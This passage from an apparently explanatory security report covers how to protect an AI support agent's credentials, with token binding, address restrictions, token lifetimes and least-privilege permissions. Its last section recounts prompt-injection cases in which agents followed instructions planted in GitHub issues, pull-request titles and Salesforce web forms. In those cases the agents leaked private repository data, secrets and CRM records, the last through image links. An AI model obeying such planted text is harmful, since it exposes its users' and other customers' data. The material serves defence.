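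A sender-constrained token works only with proof that the sender holds a particular private key. The standard for doing this inside ordinary web requests comes from Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*. For the support agent's ticketing token it works like this:

1. The agent's application generates a private key and a matching public key. Ideally the private key sits in hardware that signs with it on request but never releases it.
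2. The application asks the authorization server for an access token and attaches a proof, a short signed message that contains the public key.
3. The authorization server checks the signature and issues an access token linked to that public key, typically by putting a hash (a short fingerprint) of the key inside the token.
4. For every request to the ticketing system, the application signs a fresh proof that describes the request.
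5. The ticketing system checks the signature, compares the proof with the request, and confirms that the public key in the proof matches the one linked to the token. If any check fails, it refuses.

The signed contents of a proof from step 4 might read:

```json
{
  "jti": "c7d1f0a2-5b7e-4c39-9e41-2f8a6d3b10ce",
  "htm": "GET",
  "htu": "https://tickets.company.example/tickets/4821",
  "iat": 1796464980,
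  "ath": "(hash of the access token)"
}
```

The fields give a unique identifier, the type of request, the address, the time (10:03 UTC on 5 December 2026) and the access token that goes with the proof. A thief who finds the token in a log file can sign a proof with a new key, but that key does not match the token. If the log also contains the proof, the thief can repeat only the same type of request to the same address, and only while the service still accepts the proof. Fett and colleagues recommend accepting proofs for seconds or minutes. A service that stores the identifiers of used proofs can reject any repeat.

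The proof does not cover the body of the request or anything after a question mark in the address, where many services put search terms. An attacker who captures the proof for one search could therefore reuse it for a different search at the same address. The standard relies on the connection's encryption to keep attackers from capturing proofs, but that encryption does not protect proofs recorded in a log file.

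Services also have to enforce the binding. According to Fett and colleagues, a service that does not support DPoP will probably accept the token as an ordinary bearer token, so the binding would not stop a thief from using it there.

Refresh tokens are a less obvious gap, because DPoP binds them to a key only for public clients, which are applications that cannot keep a secret, such as those on a user's phone. A hosted support agent is a confidential client, and the standard leaves its refresh tokens unbound on the grounds that requiring the client's own credential protects them sufficiently. If that credential is a secret string stored beside the refresh token, a thief who takes both can generate a new key and get an access token bound to it, even if the agent's original private key is safe in hardware. DPoP allows the application to close this gap by proving its identity to the authorization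 server with a second private key, also held in hardware, instead of a secret string.

### Mutual TLS and network addresses

TLS encrypts web connections. Normally only the server proves its identity with a certificate, but in mutual TLS the client does too. The authorization server can link an access token to the client's certificate, and the service then accepts the token only over a connection opened with the matching private key.

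Mutual TLS ties the proof to the connection, so the proof covers everything sent over that connection, including the parts of a request that DPoP leaves out. Fett and colleagues acknowledge that methods of this kind can protect better against altered and repeated requests. They designed DPoP for cases where client certificates are unavailable or awkward to use, especially in browser applications. The support agent runs on a server, so mutual TLS suits it well where the connected services offer it.

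Address restrictions need no cryptography. The service accepts a token only from listed network addresses, such as those of the vendor's servers. According to Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025), the Drift thieves tried a stolen token on Okta's Salesforce account and failed because they connected from an unlisted address. Okta sells identity software and benefits from telling such stories, but it found the failed attempts in its own logs and matched them to details Google's investigators had published.

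This works only if the vendor publishes its addresses and the service enforces the list. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) says that both vendors had declared their address ranges before the attacks and that Salesforce can restrict connected applications to such ranges. Drift's customers could therefore have set up a workable defence for Salesforce. Many other services cannot restrict applications this way.

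Cloudflare reports that the intruder explored its Salesforce records from an address on Amazon's cloud and made the bulk copy from one at DigitalOcean, a hosting company. An allowlist limited to Drift's declared addresses would probably have blocked the bulk copy. A looser rule that admitted all of Amazon's cloud, where Drift itself ran, would have let the earlier queries through. Cloudflare now recommends address restrictions for every connection between companies.

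An administrator should also test which requests the list covers. In Okta's login product, the address check applies when a user signs in but not to later requests made with a refresh token, so it would not stop a thief who has one.

### Testing the controls against the three compromises

| Control | One token copied from a log | Vendor's whole store copied | Agent misled into misusing its access |
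|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bearer token | Works anywhere | Every token works anywhere | Requests succeed |
| DPoP or mutual TLS, private keys kept in the same store | Refused | Every token works, because the thief has the keys | Requests succeed |
| DPoP or mutual TLS, all private keys in hardware | Refused | Refused, unless the thief can also run code at the vendor | Requests succeed |
| Address restriction | Refused from other networks | Refused, unless the thief works through the vendor's network | Requests succeed |

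Binding is most useful against the theft of a single token. Its value against the theft of a whole token store depends on where the vendor keeps the private keys. If a vendor adopts DPoP but keeps each key in the same database row as its token, a thief who steals the database gets both, and binding adds almost no protection. Customers usually can't see where the keys are kept, so they should ask the vendor where it stores them and the credential it uses to refresh tokens.

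Storing keys in hardware does not stop an intruder who can run code inside the vendor's service, because that code can use the hardware to sign. Fett and colleagues say that DPoP no longer guarantees security in that situation. The intruder can sign requests while the client is online, and can try to create proofs with future dates and take them away to use later. The service receiving the requests can block these prepared proofs by requiring each proof to include a recent, unpredictable value that it issued.

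Klue's intruder had this kind of access, because the added code could have used any key that the integration service could use. An address list might also have failed, since any queries sent through that service would have come from an approved address. Binding would still have helped somewhat, because an intruder who has to stay inside the vendor's systems loses access when the vendor shuts the service down, as Klue did. Copied bearer tokens can still be used from elsewhere until someone revokes each one.

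None of these controls affects the last column. When an attacker uses a malicious ticket to make the support agent fetch another customer's contract, the request still comes from the right program and address, with the right key. Surapani and colleagues distinguish authentication, which establishes who is asking, from authorization, which decides whether the action is allowed; binding strengthens only authentication.

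### How long a stolen token stays useful

A thief can use a stolen token until it expires or until the service starts refusing it, whichever comes first. If L is the life the token has left when the thief takes it, and R is the time from the theft until revocation takes effect, the usable window W is:

W = min(L, R)

Revocation takes effect when the service starts refusing the token, which may be later than when an administrator revokes it. An API key without an expiry date stays usable until revocation takes effect.

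The Nx attackers collected secrets on 27 August and opened the private repositories on the 28th. If the stolen GitHub tokens had lasted one hour, they would have expired by then. But the attackers might have moved faster if they had known about the limit, and a script can start using stolen tokens within seconds.

The bulk copy at Cloudflare took 3 minutes 22 seconds, from 11:11:56 to 11:15:18. A token with 15 minutes left would have stayed valid for more than four times that long, but a stolen token may have less time left. If a thief takes a token at a random point in its lifetime of T seconds, starts the 202-second copy immediately and needs the token to stay valid throughout, the chance of finishing is 1 − 202/T.

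| Token's full life | Chance that it lasts long enough for Cloudflare's bulk copy |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 33% |
| 15 minutes | 78% |
| 1 hour | 94% |

These figures are favourable to the defender. Code like Klue's intruder planted can take each token soon after the authorization server issues it.

Short-lived tokens would have hindered the intruder's preparation more than the copying. Cloudflare's timeline shows the intruder active at seven points between 12 and 17 August, each several hours or more from the next. A 15-minute token would have covered only one of them, so the intruder would have had to steal a new token each time or start copying without first learning how the records were organised. The Klue thieves more or less did the latter, requesting everything they could within about a day, so short token lifetimes are only a modest obstacle.

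A refresh token removes it entirely. The thief exchanges it for a new access token whenever the old one expires, and can obtain the last one just before the refresh token stops working. If Lr and Rr are the refresh token's remaining life and time to revocation, and A is the life of an access token, the window grows to as much as:

W = min(Lr, Rr) + A

Konthalapally's *When OAuth Tokens Go Rogue* reports that the Drift thieves took refresh tokens as well as access tokens. The intruder entered Cloudflare's Salesforce account late on 12 August, and Salesloft did not revoke the connections until the 20th. A working refresh token therefore gave the intruder more than seven days of access, and cutting the access token's lifetime from an hour to 15 minutes would have shortened that by only 45 minutes. Where each use of a refresh token yields a new one with a full lifetime, as at Microsoft, the thief's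 access may never expire and ends only when the tokens are revoked.

Lodderstedt and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to cancel each refresh token after a single use. If the thief and the agent both present the same token, the authorization server detects the reuse and ends the grant. The server cannot tell which of them is the thief, so the agent also loses access and someone has to reconnect it. The server also cannot detect the theft until the second of them tries to refresh. By then, the thief may already have used an access token to complete a three-minute copy of the data.

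After the breach, Cloudflare began replacing the secrets for its connected services every week. On that schedule, a secret stolen at a random moment still works for three and a half days on average, so weekly replacement would not have stopped the bulk copy. It does help against thieves who collect keys and try them later, a real risk because owners are slow to revoke them. IBTimes UK's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Credential Leak Hits Zapier, PostHog and Postman* quotes researchers who found that more than 60% of the leaked npm tokens still worked after the November 2025 wave.

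### The Agent Authenticator

Ganesan's Agent Authenticator, proposed in November 2026, combines several of these controls. It borrows from passkeys, which are login keys that a person's phone or computer holds in hardware and that sign only for the website they belong to. A passkey needs a human gesture at each use, so an agent cannot use one alone. The proposal has a separate program, called the authenticator, hold one key for each agent and service in secure hardware. The language model and everything it starts can request a signature but cannot read the keys.

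For the support agent's access to the cloud control plane, the design would work as follows:

1. The authenticator creates a key for the cloud service and produces evidence of how well the hardware protects it.
2. An engineer reads a plain-language draft of what the agent may do, for example add up to two servers until Friday, and signs it with a passkey. This signed statement is the mandate.
3. When the agent wants to add a server, the software that runs the agent reads the service's identity from the live connection and passes it to the authenticator. The model cannot choose it.
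4. The authenticator checks the action against the mandate and signs. If the mandate lists the action as risky, it first sends a summary to the engineer's phone, and the engineer's approval covers that one action only.
5. The cloud service checks the signature, the mandate and any approval, then issues a short-lived access token bound to the agent's key with DPoP.

A script that searches the agent's environment would find no usable key, and a misled agent could act only within the mandate. Ganesan compares the design with five past incidents and judges from the incident reports that it would have blocked three, including Nx and Shai-Hulud, and contained the other two. Nobody has built the full system yet, so its security, speed and ease of use have not been measured.

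The claim about Shai-Hulud has some outside support. Elastic Security Labs reports that the August 2026 worm could spread only with npm tokens allowed to publish without a second factor. A registry that required a person to approve each release would have blocked that route, even without the rest of the design.

The claim about Nx is weaker because the malware took whatever credentials it found on developers' machines, including ones the developers kept for their own work. Moving the agent's keys into hardware does not protect a personal access token that a developer has left in a file. Some services also won't support any of the proposed methods. For these, the authenticator would fetch an ordinary token through a broker and keep it from the model, but anyone who stole the token could still use it.

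On ordinary computers, hardware can protect a key without identifying the program that requests a signature. The authenticator would therefore have to check in software that the request came from an agent it had launched, and an intruder with administrator rights could defeat that check. In the cloud, the design can restrict keys to servers whose software matches an approved fingerprint. This restriction might have denied keys to the altered service at Klue, but not if Klue's release process had automatically approved the fingerprint of any code submitted from its developers' accounts.

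The approvals in step 4 also depend on the engineer reading each request. If a support agent asked 40 times a day, the engineer would soon be tapping "approve" on a phone without reading. Ganesan says only user studies can show how carefully people would review such requests.

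## Set permissions in each connected system

Hardware keys and address lists don't help when an attacker misleads the agent or works from inside a vendor's systems. The damage then depends on what the credential can do in each connected system, and companies often give it too much access. Noyan writes in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that companies typically give an agent a fixed set of credentials at setup, covering every tool its role might need.

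*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common software frameworks for running agents and found that they control which tools an agent has but do not, by default, check whether each call is allowed. A thief with the agent's token bypasses that software anyway. Surapani and colleagues want limits on the details of each call, such as the record or recipient, and on how much data it returns. If the CRM or cloud service enforces those limits itself, they apply to a thief as well as to the agent.

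### Customer records and tickets

A CRM connector often has the same rights as the person who set it up. An outside agent that connects through Headless 360, Salesforce's interface for such agents, can create, read, change and delete whatever the logged-in user can, according to Salesforce's *Headless Doesn’t Mean Ungoverned*. Some connectors have needed more than the user's own rights. Ampersand, which builds Salesforce connections for other software companies, says in *Tighten your agents' guardrails in your customers' Salesforce with External Client Apps* (2026) that the standard route required the customer's administrator to grant "Use Any API Client". It describes this as a powerful permission that many security teams are now reluctant to approve. Ampersand was advertising its support for the newer route, External Client Apps.

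Salesforce gives an example similar to the support agent, in which an agent has to identify a customer and understand the customer's past cases. Salesforce advises writing a list of the agent's actions first, then granting only the access those actions require. Here, that is read access to accounts, contacts, cases and the fields that hold case history. Field-level security can hide a payment method stored on the same record. A ready-made role for service staff would also have given the agent access to the sales pipeline, billing data and internal notes. If the agent has to open cases too, the company can list the fields it may fill in. The example in Salesforce's *Build Secure and Compliant AI Agents* has five: contact, description, subject, priority and status.

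This advice is hard to follow in Headless 360 itself. Salesforce wants permissions designed for the agent, but it also wants every call to run as the logged-in user, so that each call is logged under a person's name. A business using Headless 360 then can't narrow the agent's permissions in the CRM without also narrowing that user's. It would need another layer, such as Salesforce's Agent Fabric, to restrict the agent's tool calls.

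For connections between servers, Salesforce's *Architecting Inbound Governance with External Client Apps* recommends a dedicated user for each connector. That user has its own permissions, can use only the API and can log in only from listed addresses. The log then shows the connector's name instead of an employee's, but this suits a support agent that customer tickets can trigger when no employee is logged in. Salesforce includes five licences for such users in its Enterprise, Unlimited and Performance editions. A company with more connectors must get more licences or share users between connectors, which usually gives each connector access it doesn't need.

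Many vendors' applications log in to Salesforce under a definition that the vendor controls. The customer's administrators can't apply their own policies to such an application until they install it locally. Salesforce advises administrators to review the applications in use and install any that aren't yet installed.

Limits on bulk export have to cover every export route. Salesforce's *Get Started with Transaction Security* describes a policy that blocks anyone from exporting more than 1,000 rows of a report. But the intruder at Cloudflare used a different route, the Bulk API. Salesforce logs those downloads as a separate event, described in *BulkApiResultEvent*, and customers must pay for an add-on to see it. A thief can also split one large export into many small ones. Limiting which records the connector can read is more dependable, because no export can contain a record that its user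 cannot read. For example, the support agent could be allowed to read only the records of customers with open tickets.

The support agent has no reason to export records in bulk, delete them or change who can see them, so any such request should require a person's approval. To find excess permissions, the company can compare what the agent is allowed to read with what it has read. Salesforce's Event Monitoring logs the application, user, type of record and operation for each call. The agent may not need access to a type of record it hasn't opened for three months.

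A thief who gets into the ticketing system can reach other systems mainly by using secrets that customers and staff have pasted into tickets. The agent needs only the current ticket and perhaps the same customer's earlier ones. Blocking its access to the rest of the archive greatly reduces the thief's chance of finding a key, as the earlier calculation showed. The company can also scan tickets as they arrive, using a scanner like the one Cloudflare built after the Drift theft, which looked for known key formats and for strings random enough to be keys. The scanner could replace any key with a marker and tell the customer to revoke it. Attachments need their own scan or a separate permission. Replies to an address that is not on the ticket should need a person's approval.

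### Messaging

Staff paste keys into chat too, as someone did with the monitoring key in the running example. Other services send sign-in and password-reset links there, and a link that logs in whoever clicks it works as a bearer token until it expires. An intruder who can post as the support bot can also exploit colleagues' trust, because a request from the bot to open a link or approve a login would look routine to the engineer on duty.

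In Slack, what an application can read depends on its token type. A bot with permission to read channel history can read only the channels someone has added it to, while a token that acts for a user may cover everything that user can read. Posting is harder to restrict. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to work out an agent's permissions, notes that Slack's standard permission for sending messages typically lets an agent write to anyone in the workspace. The paper suggests checking the recipient of each planned message, which requires software between the agent and Slack.

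The support agent needs messaging only to alert the engineer on duty. An incoming webhook, a secret web address that posts to one chosen channel, is enough for this and can't read anything. If the agent needs the engineer's answer, the company can add the bot to a dedicated channel. The bot can also post ticket numbers instead of links, so that engineers get used to opening tickets themselves and a link from the bot would look suspicious.

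A person should approve any request to add the bot to another channel, invite a guest or post in a channel shared with another company. The bot has more access than it needs if it belongs to channels it never uses, or if it can search messages but only posts them.

### Monitoring

Some monitoring keys only let the holder send measurements, while others let them read every log, change alarms or create more keys. Attackers usually reach other systems through logs, because a program that fails may record the whole request it was making, including the token. Goel describes an agent that starts an automated build, which fails and writes API keys into an error log. Monitoring systems also often store credentials for the systems they monitor.

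The support agent needs to know how busy the servers are, so it needs access to measurements but not logs. If the monitoring system has separate permissions for the two, limiting the agent's key to measurements prevents an intruder from using that key to read logs. Muting an alarm, shortening the time that logs are kept and creating a key should each require a person's approval, since an intruder could use the first two to hide.

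Engineers and other programs still read the logs, so secrets should not get into them. The company should redact logs before storing them, because stored logs soon have copies in search indexes and backups:

1. The program leaves out fields that normally hold secrets, such as passwords and authorization headers.
2. A collector on the company's own machines looks for known key formats in the remaining text and replaces each match with a marker.
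3. The monitoring service scans again on arrival. If it finds a key, it alerts the owner, who revokes the key.

Goel rates this kind of filtering as easy to add, but notes that it doesn't fix the underlying problem and can remove too much or too little. A strict filter may delete an order number that an engineer needs, while a loose one misses passwords.

A monitoring system's access to other systems also needs limits. Salesforce describes a connector that sends the CRM's activity logs to Splunk, a monitoring product. The connector has its own user account, which can log in only from fixed addresses and has permission to read those logs. If Splunk connected through an administrator's account instead, an intruder in Splunk could take over the CRM.

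### Provisioning and infrastructure changes

The support agent's provisioning key can create customer accounts and turn on features. The right to create accounts is dangerous because a thief can create their own, which will remain after the stolen key is replaced. If the provisioning system also assigns roles, the thief could make it an administrator account.

The agent only needs to switch on features from a fixed list for existing customers whose contracts include them. A person should approve new accounts and any change of role. If a list of accounts created with the agent's key is still empty after several months of normal work, the agent probably doesn't need permission to create them.

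Some companies also let agents change the infrastructure itself, often through Terraform. This tool compares a written description of the servers and permissions a company wants with what exists, and lists the differences in a plan file. The company can use separate identities for planning and applying the changes:

1. The agent edits the description.
2. A planning identity, which can read the infrastructure but not change it, produces the plan.
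3. An engineer checks the plan for deletions, new identities and changes of permission.
4. An applying identity, which the agent cannot use, carries out that exact plan.

This fails if the agent can start step 4 itself or edit the script that runs it. Goel describes how an agent in a restricted environment may gain privileges by triggering an automated pipeline that holds production credentials. The planning identity also needs protection, because Terraform's record of existing infrastructure can contain passwords in plain text. Producing a plan can also run code from the description, so the planning machine should not hold the applying identity's credential.

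AWS's free IAM Policy Autopilot can help write the policy for the identity that applies a Terraform plan. Since August 2026, it has been able to read the plan and produce a policy limited to creating, reading, updating and deleting the resources in it, according to AWS's *IAM Policy Autopilot now supports Terraform plan files* (2026). The engineer should review the plan before generating the policy, because if the plan creates an unwanted administrator, the policy would permit it.

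### The cloud control plane

AWS has more than 20,000 permissions across over 400 services. It refuses any request that no policy allows, so a new identity starts with no access. *IAM Policy Autopilot* (Filieri, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) explains how identities end up with more access than they need. Writing a precise policy takes expertise, so AWS offers 1,473 ready-made ones and advises customers to start with these and narrow them later. Developers in a hurry attach full administrator access and indefinitely put off narrowing it. Filieri and colleagues work at AWS and have a tool to promote, but they are describing a weakness in their own company's product.

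The most dangerous cloud rights are those that change permissions or issue keys. Someone who can attach policies to their own account can give themselves every other right. Someone who can create keys for other users can act as those users, and someone who can start a server with a chosen role can use that role from inside the server. A person should approve every use of these rights, and the support agent needs none of them. Even read-only access can help an attacker reach other systems if it covers environment variables, as happened at Vercel.

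The support agent can add up to two servers with quite narrow permissions. On AWS, the company can put the servers in a group with a minimum and a maximum size, and set the maximum two above the usual number. It can then let the agent choose a size within those limits, but not edit the group. A thief with permission to edit the group could raise the maximum or change what new servers run.

A permission boundary protects against mistakes in the agent's own policy. It is a separate policy that sets the most an identity can do, whatever other permissions someone attaches to it later. The boundary grants nothing by itself. Organisations can set a further limit over all their accounts, and an explicit denial in any of these policies overrides every approval:

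final permission = (agent's policy ∩ boundary ∩ organisation's policy) − explicit denials

Suppose an engineer has given the support agent too broad a policy by mistake.

| Action | Agent's policy | Boundary | Organisation's policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read server load | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allowed |
| Set the size of the support server group | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allowed |
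| Create a key for another user | Allows | No mention | Allows | Refused |
| Restart a server | No mention | Allows | Allows | Refused |
| Set the size of a group in a foreign region | Allows | Allows | Denies | Refused |

In the third row, the boundary corrects the engineer's mistake. In the fourth, the boundary allows a restart, but the agent can't perform one because its own policy doesn't grant that permission.

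Boundaries have two gaps that a company should check. First, a policy attached to a resource, such as a storage folder, can sometimes grant access that the boundary does not limit. Second, an identity that can create other identities could create one without a boundary and use that instead. AWS lets a company require every new identity to have the same boundary, but the company also has to stop the original identity from removing or editing the boundary.

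AWS offers an unused access analysis that helps find excess permissions by comparing those granted with those used. It works best after the agent has handled its rarer tasks, because a permission needed only at the end of the year will look unused in June.

### Deriving minimal permissions automatically

Writing all these permissions by hand is slow, so researchers have built tools that derive them from a program's code or an agent's plan. IAM Policy Autopilot finds the calls to AWS in a program's code, looks up the permissions each call needs and writes a policy. It also includes permissions for indirect actions that the code doesn't mention. For example, if a program saves a file in encrypted storage, the storage service may request an encryption key on the program's behalf, and the program needs permission for that too.

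Filieri and colleagues first tested the tool on ten small applications, each written in four programming languages. They counted a policy as sufficient if the application could be deployed and run without a permission error. They compared the tool with Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model since superseded, which they gave three prompts, with and without irrelevant project files. They also worked out a minimal policy for each application and counted how many extra actions the tool's and the model's policies allowed.

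| Source of the policy | Sufficient policies | Actions allowed, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| IAM Policy Autopilot | 90% | 2.2 to 4.4 times, depending on the language |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 19% to 90%, depending on the prompt and files | About 1.45 times |
| Best combination of AWS's ready-made policies | Chosen to cover every required action | 51 times |

Claude's policies were narrower, but how often they worked depended heavily on the prompt. With the plainest prompt, Claude sometimes left placeholders instead of resource names. The tool gives the same answer every time, but it failed on one application because its list of indirectly needed permissions was missing an entry. Filieri and colleagues have since added it.

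They then tested the tool on a live chatbot. For each of 12 parts, they replaced the developers' policy with the tool's, ran typical tasks, checked for refused requests and restored the old policy. Eleven parts worked. In the other, 12 of 16 test scenarios failed because the code read its settings through a helper library that the tool did not recognise.

Across the 12 parts, the tool's policies allowed 586 actions and the developers' allowed 937. That is a 37% reduction, smaller than the roughly 60% reported in the paper's abstract, and one part accounts for about three quarters of it. The tool also often allows an action on every resource of a type where the developers had named particular ones, so a policy with fewer actions can still give access to more data.

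It is harder to tell from code which permissions an agent needs, because the agent chooses its calls as it works. If run on the support agent's cloud connector, the tool would produce a policy for everything the connector offers, including tools the agent never needs. MiniScope, a system by Zhu and colleagues, starts from the agent's planned calls instead. It uses the OAuth scopes of ten applications, including Gmail, Slack and Notion, to list which calls each permission allows. For each request, it finds the set of permissions that covers all the planned calls with the lowest total weight, where a permission that allows more calls has a higher weight. It then asks the user to approve any new permissions and blocks calls outside the approved set.

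Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on requests written by a language model, since few real ones are public. MiniScope added 1 to 6% to the running time. When they asked AI models to choose the permissions instead, proprietary models matched MiniScope's answer 70 to 83% of the time and open models 20 to 34%. This comparison treats MiniScope's answer as correct, so it measures how well models solve that problem, not how safe the result is.

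Zhu and colleagues found six ChatGPT and Claude connectors that requested more permissions in 2025 than their advertised functions needed.

| Connector | Calls the requested permissions allowed | Calls allowed by the minimal permissions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT to Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT to Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
| ChatGPT to Notion | 32 | 13 |
| ChatGPT to Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
| Claude to Google's file storage | 45 | 27 |
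| Claude to Notion | 32 | 29 |

ChatGPT's Google connectors had permission to change and delete emails and calendar events, although the product only offered functions for reading them. The vendors may have corrected these permissions since, but an administrator can check any connector for excess permissions by comparing its consent screen with its list of functions.

*Aletheia* (2026) tests more directly which permissions a coding agent needs. It runs a task with all the requested permissions, then reruns it with individual permissions removed to check whether the agent can still finish. A company could test the support agent the same way on old tickets.

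### When there is no single smallest permission

All these tools assume that each task has one narrowest set of permissions that is sufficient for it. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, tested that assumption on the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish. A set of permissions is sufficient if it allows every operation the task needs, and it is narrower than another set only if the other set allows all the same operations and more. Two sufficient sets can each allow something the other does not, and then neither is narrower.

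This happened in 29.8 to 33.3% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's business services, and in 3.2% of Google tasks. Xu built the tasks by grouping related operations in the tables, so the figures don't measure how often working agents meet the problem. In one Google case, the task is to read information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, and either of two permissions is enough. The first allows 286 operations, including changes to BigQuery data. The second is read-only but allows 565 operations across 27 services. The read-only permission is the better choice for a company worried about damage, but the first is better if the main worry is leaks.

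Permissions that allow the same task can differ greatly in how much other access they give. For listing and creating OAuth grants, Microsoft offers one sufficient permission that reaches 355 endpoints (addresses for particular operations) and another that reaches 11. Microsoft gives both its highest privilege level, 4, so an administrator can't distinguish them by level alone. The number of endpoints is also an incomplete measure of risk, because anyone who can create grants can use them to obtain more access.

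AI models choose permissions reasonably well but not reliably. Xu offered six leading models a mix of minimal and larger permissions in 1,708 decisions. The models picked a minimal permission 99% of the time, but in 22.1% of decisions another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's measures of risk: total operations, changes to data, services reached and administrative powers. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the permission.

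### Whether narrow permissions cost too much

Administrators can fairly object that narrow permissions can stop an agent halfway through a job, and that someone then has to find out why. In the chatbot test, one missing permission caused most of the failures in a central part of the system. Letting a model choose the permissions does not remove the problem. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark in which leading models withheld access that tasks needed and granted access that the tasks did not need.

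When Goel repeated the earlier tests with defences in place, the agent's success rate fell only modestly. Limiting the agent to an approved list of tools ended its unnecessary use of a command shell, but its success rate fell from 70% to 60%, a difference of one run in ten that could be chance. Removing secrets from the environment, or checking scripts before they ran, stopped the leaks in those two scenarios without lowering the success rate. Real work is more varied than four test scenarios, so a company should expect more failures than this at first.

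Approval prompts also take time, and people soon stop reading them. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, Zhu and colleagues found that 18 to 60% of requests needed a confirmation, depending on how cautious the user was. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approved about 93% of its permission prompts. People are more likely to notice a bad action if they are asked only about rare and serious ones, such as creating an account.

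No one has measured how many hours this work takes for a typical agent. Filieri and colleagues leave the effort of refining their tool's policies to future research, and Surapani and colleagues say that tests of least privilege should count wrongly refused requests and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks. A company can limit the work by starting with the easiest restrictions. Blocking the creation of keys and accounts takes little work and rarely affects a support agent, because it has no reason to create either. Deciding which of 40 fields on a customer record the agent needs takes much longer. Ibrahim and Li say that listing every action an agent may take is infeasible and that limiting the resources it can access is more realistic.

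The chatbot experiment also suggests a safe way to introduce limits. The company changes one connector at a time, replays typical tickets, checks for refused requests and keeps the old policy ready to restore. It should set a date for deleting the old policy, because otherwise someone may restore the broad permissions at the first complaint and leave them in place.

### The support agent before and after

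Suppose the company originally connected the support agent in a hurry, using broad ready-made roles. This is a worse starting point than the earlier map, where the cloud account could only add servers. The permissions in this example are invented, but each change uses a control described above.

| System | Before | After | Only with a person's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRM | Read, change and export all records | Read contact and contract fields for customers with open tickets | Any change to a record |
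| Ticketing | Read and edit every ticket and attachment | Read and answer tickets in the support queue, and read the same customer's earlier tickets, with secrets removed | Replies to an address not on the ticket |
| Messaging | Read and post in all public channels | Post in the on-duty channel | Posts in any other channel |
| Monitoring | Read measurements and logs, change alarms, create keys | Read server load | Muting an alarm |
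| Provisioning | Create accounts, assign roles, switch on any feature | Switch on features that an existing customer's contract includes | New customer accounts |
| Cloud control plane | Administrator | Read the size of one server group and change it within fixed limits | Anything above the maximum size |

In the last column, the agent prepares a request and an employee carries it out under their own account, so the agent's credential never has the extra permission. A thief with the messaging credential can no longer read the monitoring key in the chat channel, and a thief with the cloud credential can't create keys. The ticketing credential is still the most likely to give a thief access to other systems, because redaction will miss some secrets.

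Noyan proposes forbidding dangerous combinations of permissions as well as limiting each one. The support agent still has such a combination, because it can read the contract of any customer with an open ticket and can message customers. The company cannot forbid this combination because the agent needs both permissions to do its job, so a malicious ticket could exploit it.

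## Limit the damage from a manipulated agent with valid credentials

The support agent has to read contracts and write to customers, so an attacker can use a malicious ticket to misuse both permissions even after the company has narrowed every credential. The connected systems can't distinguish the resulting requests from legitimate ones, because the token, key and address are all genuine and the requests carry no record of the text that led the agent to make them. Surapani and colleagues therefore want every tool call checked against both the authority graph and the content graph they recommend.

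Researchers have shown this problem in demonstrations on GitHub's MCP server, coding agents that run inside GitHub, and Salesforce's Agentforce.

### GitHub's MCP server, May 2025

GitHub's official MCP server lets an agent read and change a user's repositories. For Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner set up a demonstration account with one public repository and several private ones. They filed an issue in the public repository, as any GitHub user could, and put instructions for the agent in it. The account's user then asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted issue and copied material from the private repositories into a public pull request (a proposed change). The material included the invented user's salary and plans to move abroad.

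Every tool worked as designed, so Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem by changing its server. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* calls the combination behind the problem the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out.

In August 2025, GitHub (2025) added a partial safeguard that scans the server's tool calls on public repositories for secrets. It can catch a pasted API key, but it would probably have missed what leaked in the demonstration, because a salary doesn't look like a key.

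### Comment and Control, April 2026

In tests in 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan and two researchers from Johns Hopkins University used a crafted pull-request title to make coding agents leak secrets. The agents run in GitHub Actions, which starts scripts called workflows in response to repository events. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, the method worked against Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. The researchers put instructions in titles, comments or hidden text, and the agents then found credentials in their own environment and disclosed them through GitHub. Only the attack on Copilot required someone on the victim's side to act, by assigning the issue to Copilot.

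All three companies confirmed the findings, but their fixes were narrow. Google added warnings to the agent's instructions and left its tools unchanged. Anthropic rated the problem critical and blocked one command. Guan believes a modified version of the attack would still work there, but had not tried a full bypass. GitHub called the problem a known architectural limitation.

Fendley, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Comment and Control*, then measured how common the weakness was. They collected 112,568 GitHub workflows and built a tool to find ones an outsider could hijack. The tool tested suspected workflows on private copies with fake secrets and found 4,174 that were vulnerable, or 3.7% of the collection. The collection included workflows that don't use an agent, so the share among those that do is probably higher. By the time of writing, they had received seven acknowledgements and seven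 fixes or mitigations.

A fix may not reach every copy of the faulty code. GitHub corrected an official workflow template in February 2026, but *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) found 93 workflows that still used the old version.

### SalesBleed, September 2026

SalesBleed is the closest of the three to the support agent's situation. Zenity Labs, a security research team, found that an outsider could plant instructions in Agentforce through Web-to-Lead, Salesforce's standard form for sales enquiries. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, and Antipov (2026), in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM*, describe the chain:

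1. The outsider submits an enquiry with instructions in its text, and Salesforce stores it as an ordinary record.
2. An employee later asks Agentforce to process the enquiry. The agent follows the planted text and looks up other companies' accounts.
3. The agent puts company names and deal sizes into the web address of an image and includes the image in its answer.
4. The employee's browser loads the image, which sends the address, and the data in it, to the outsider's server. The employee doesn't have to click anything.

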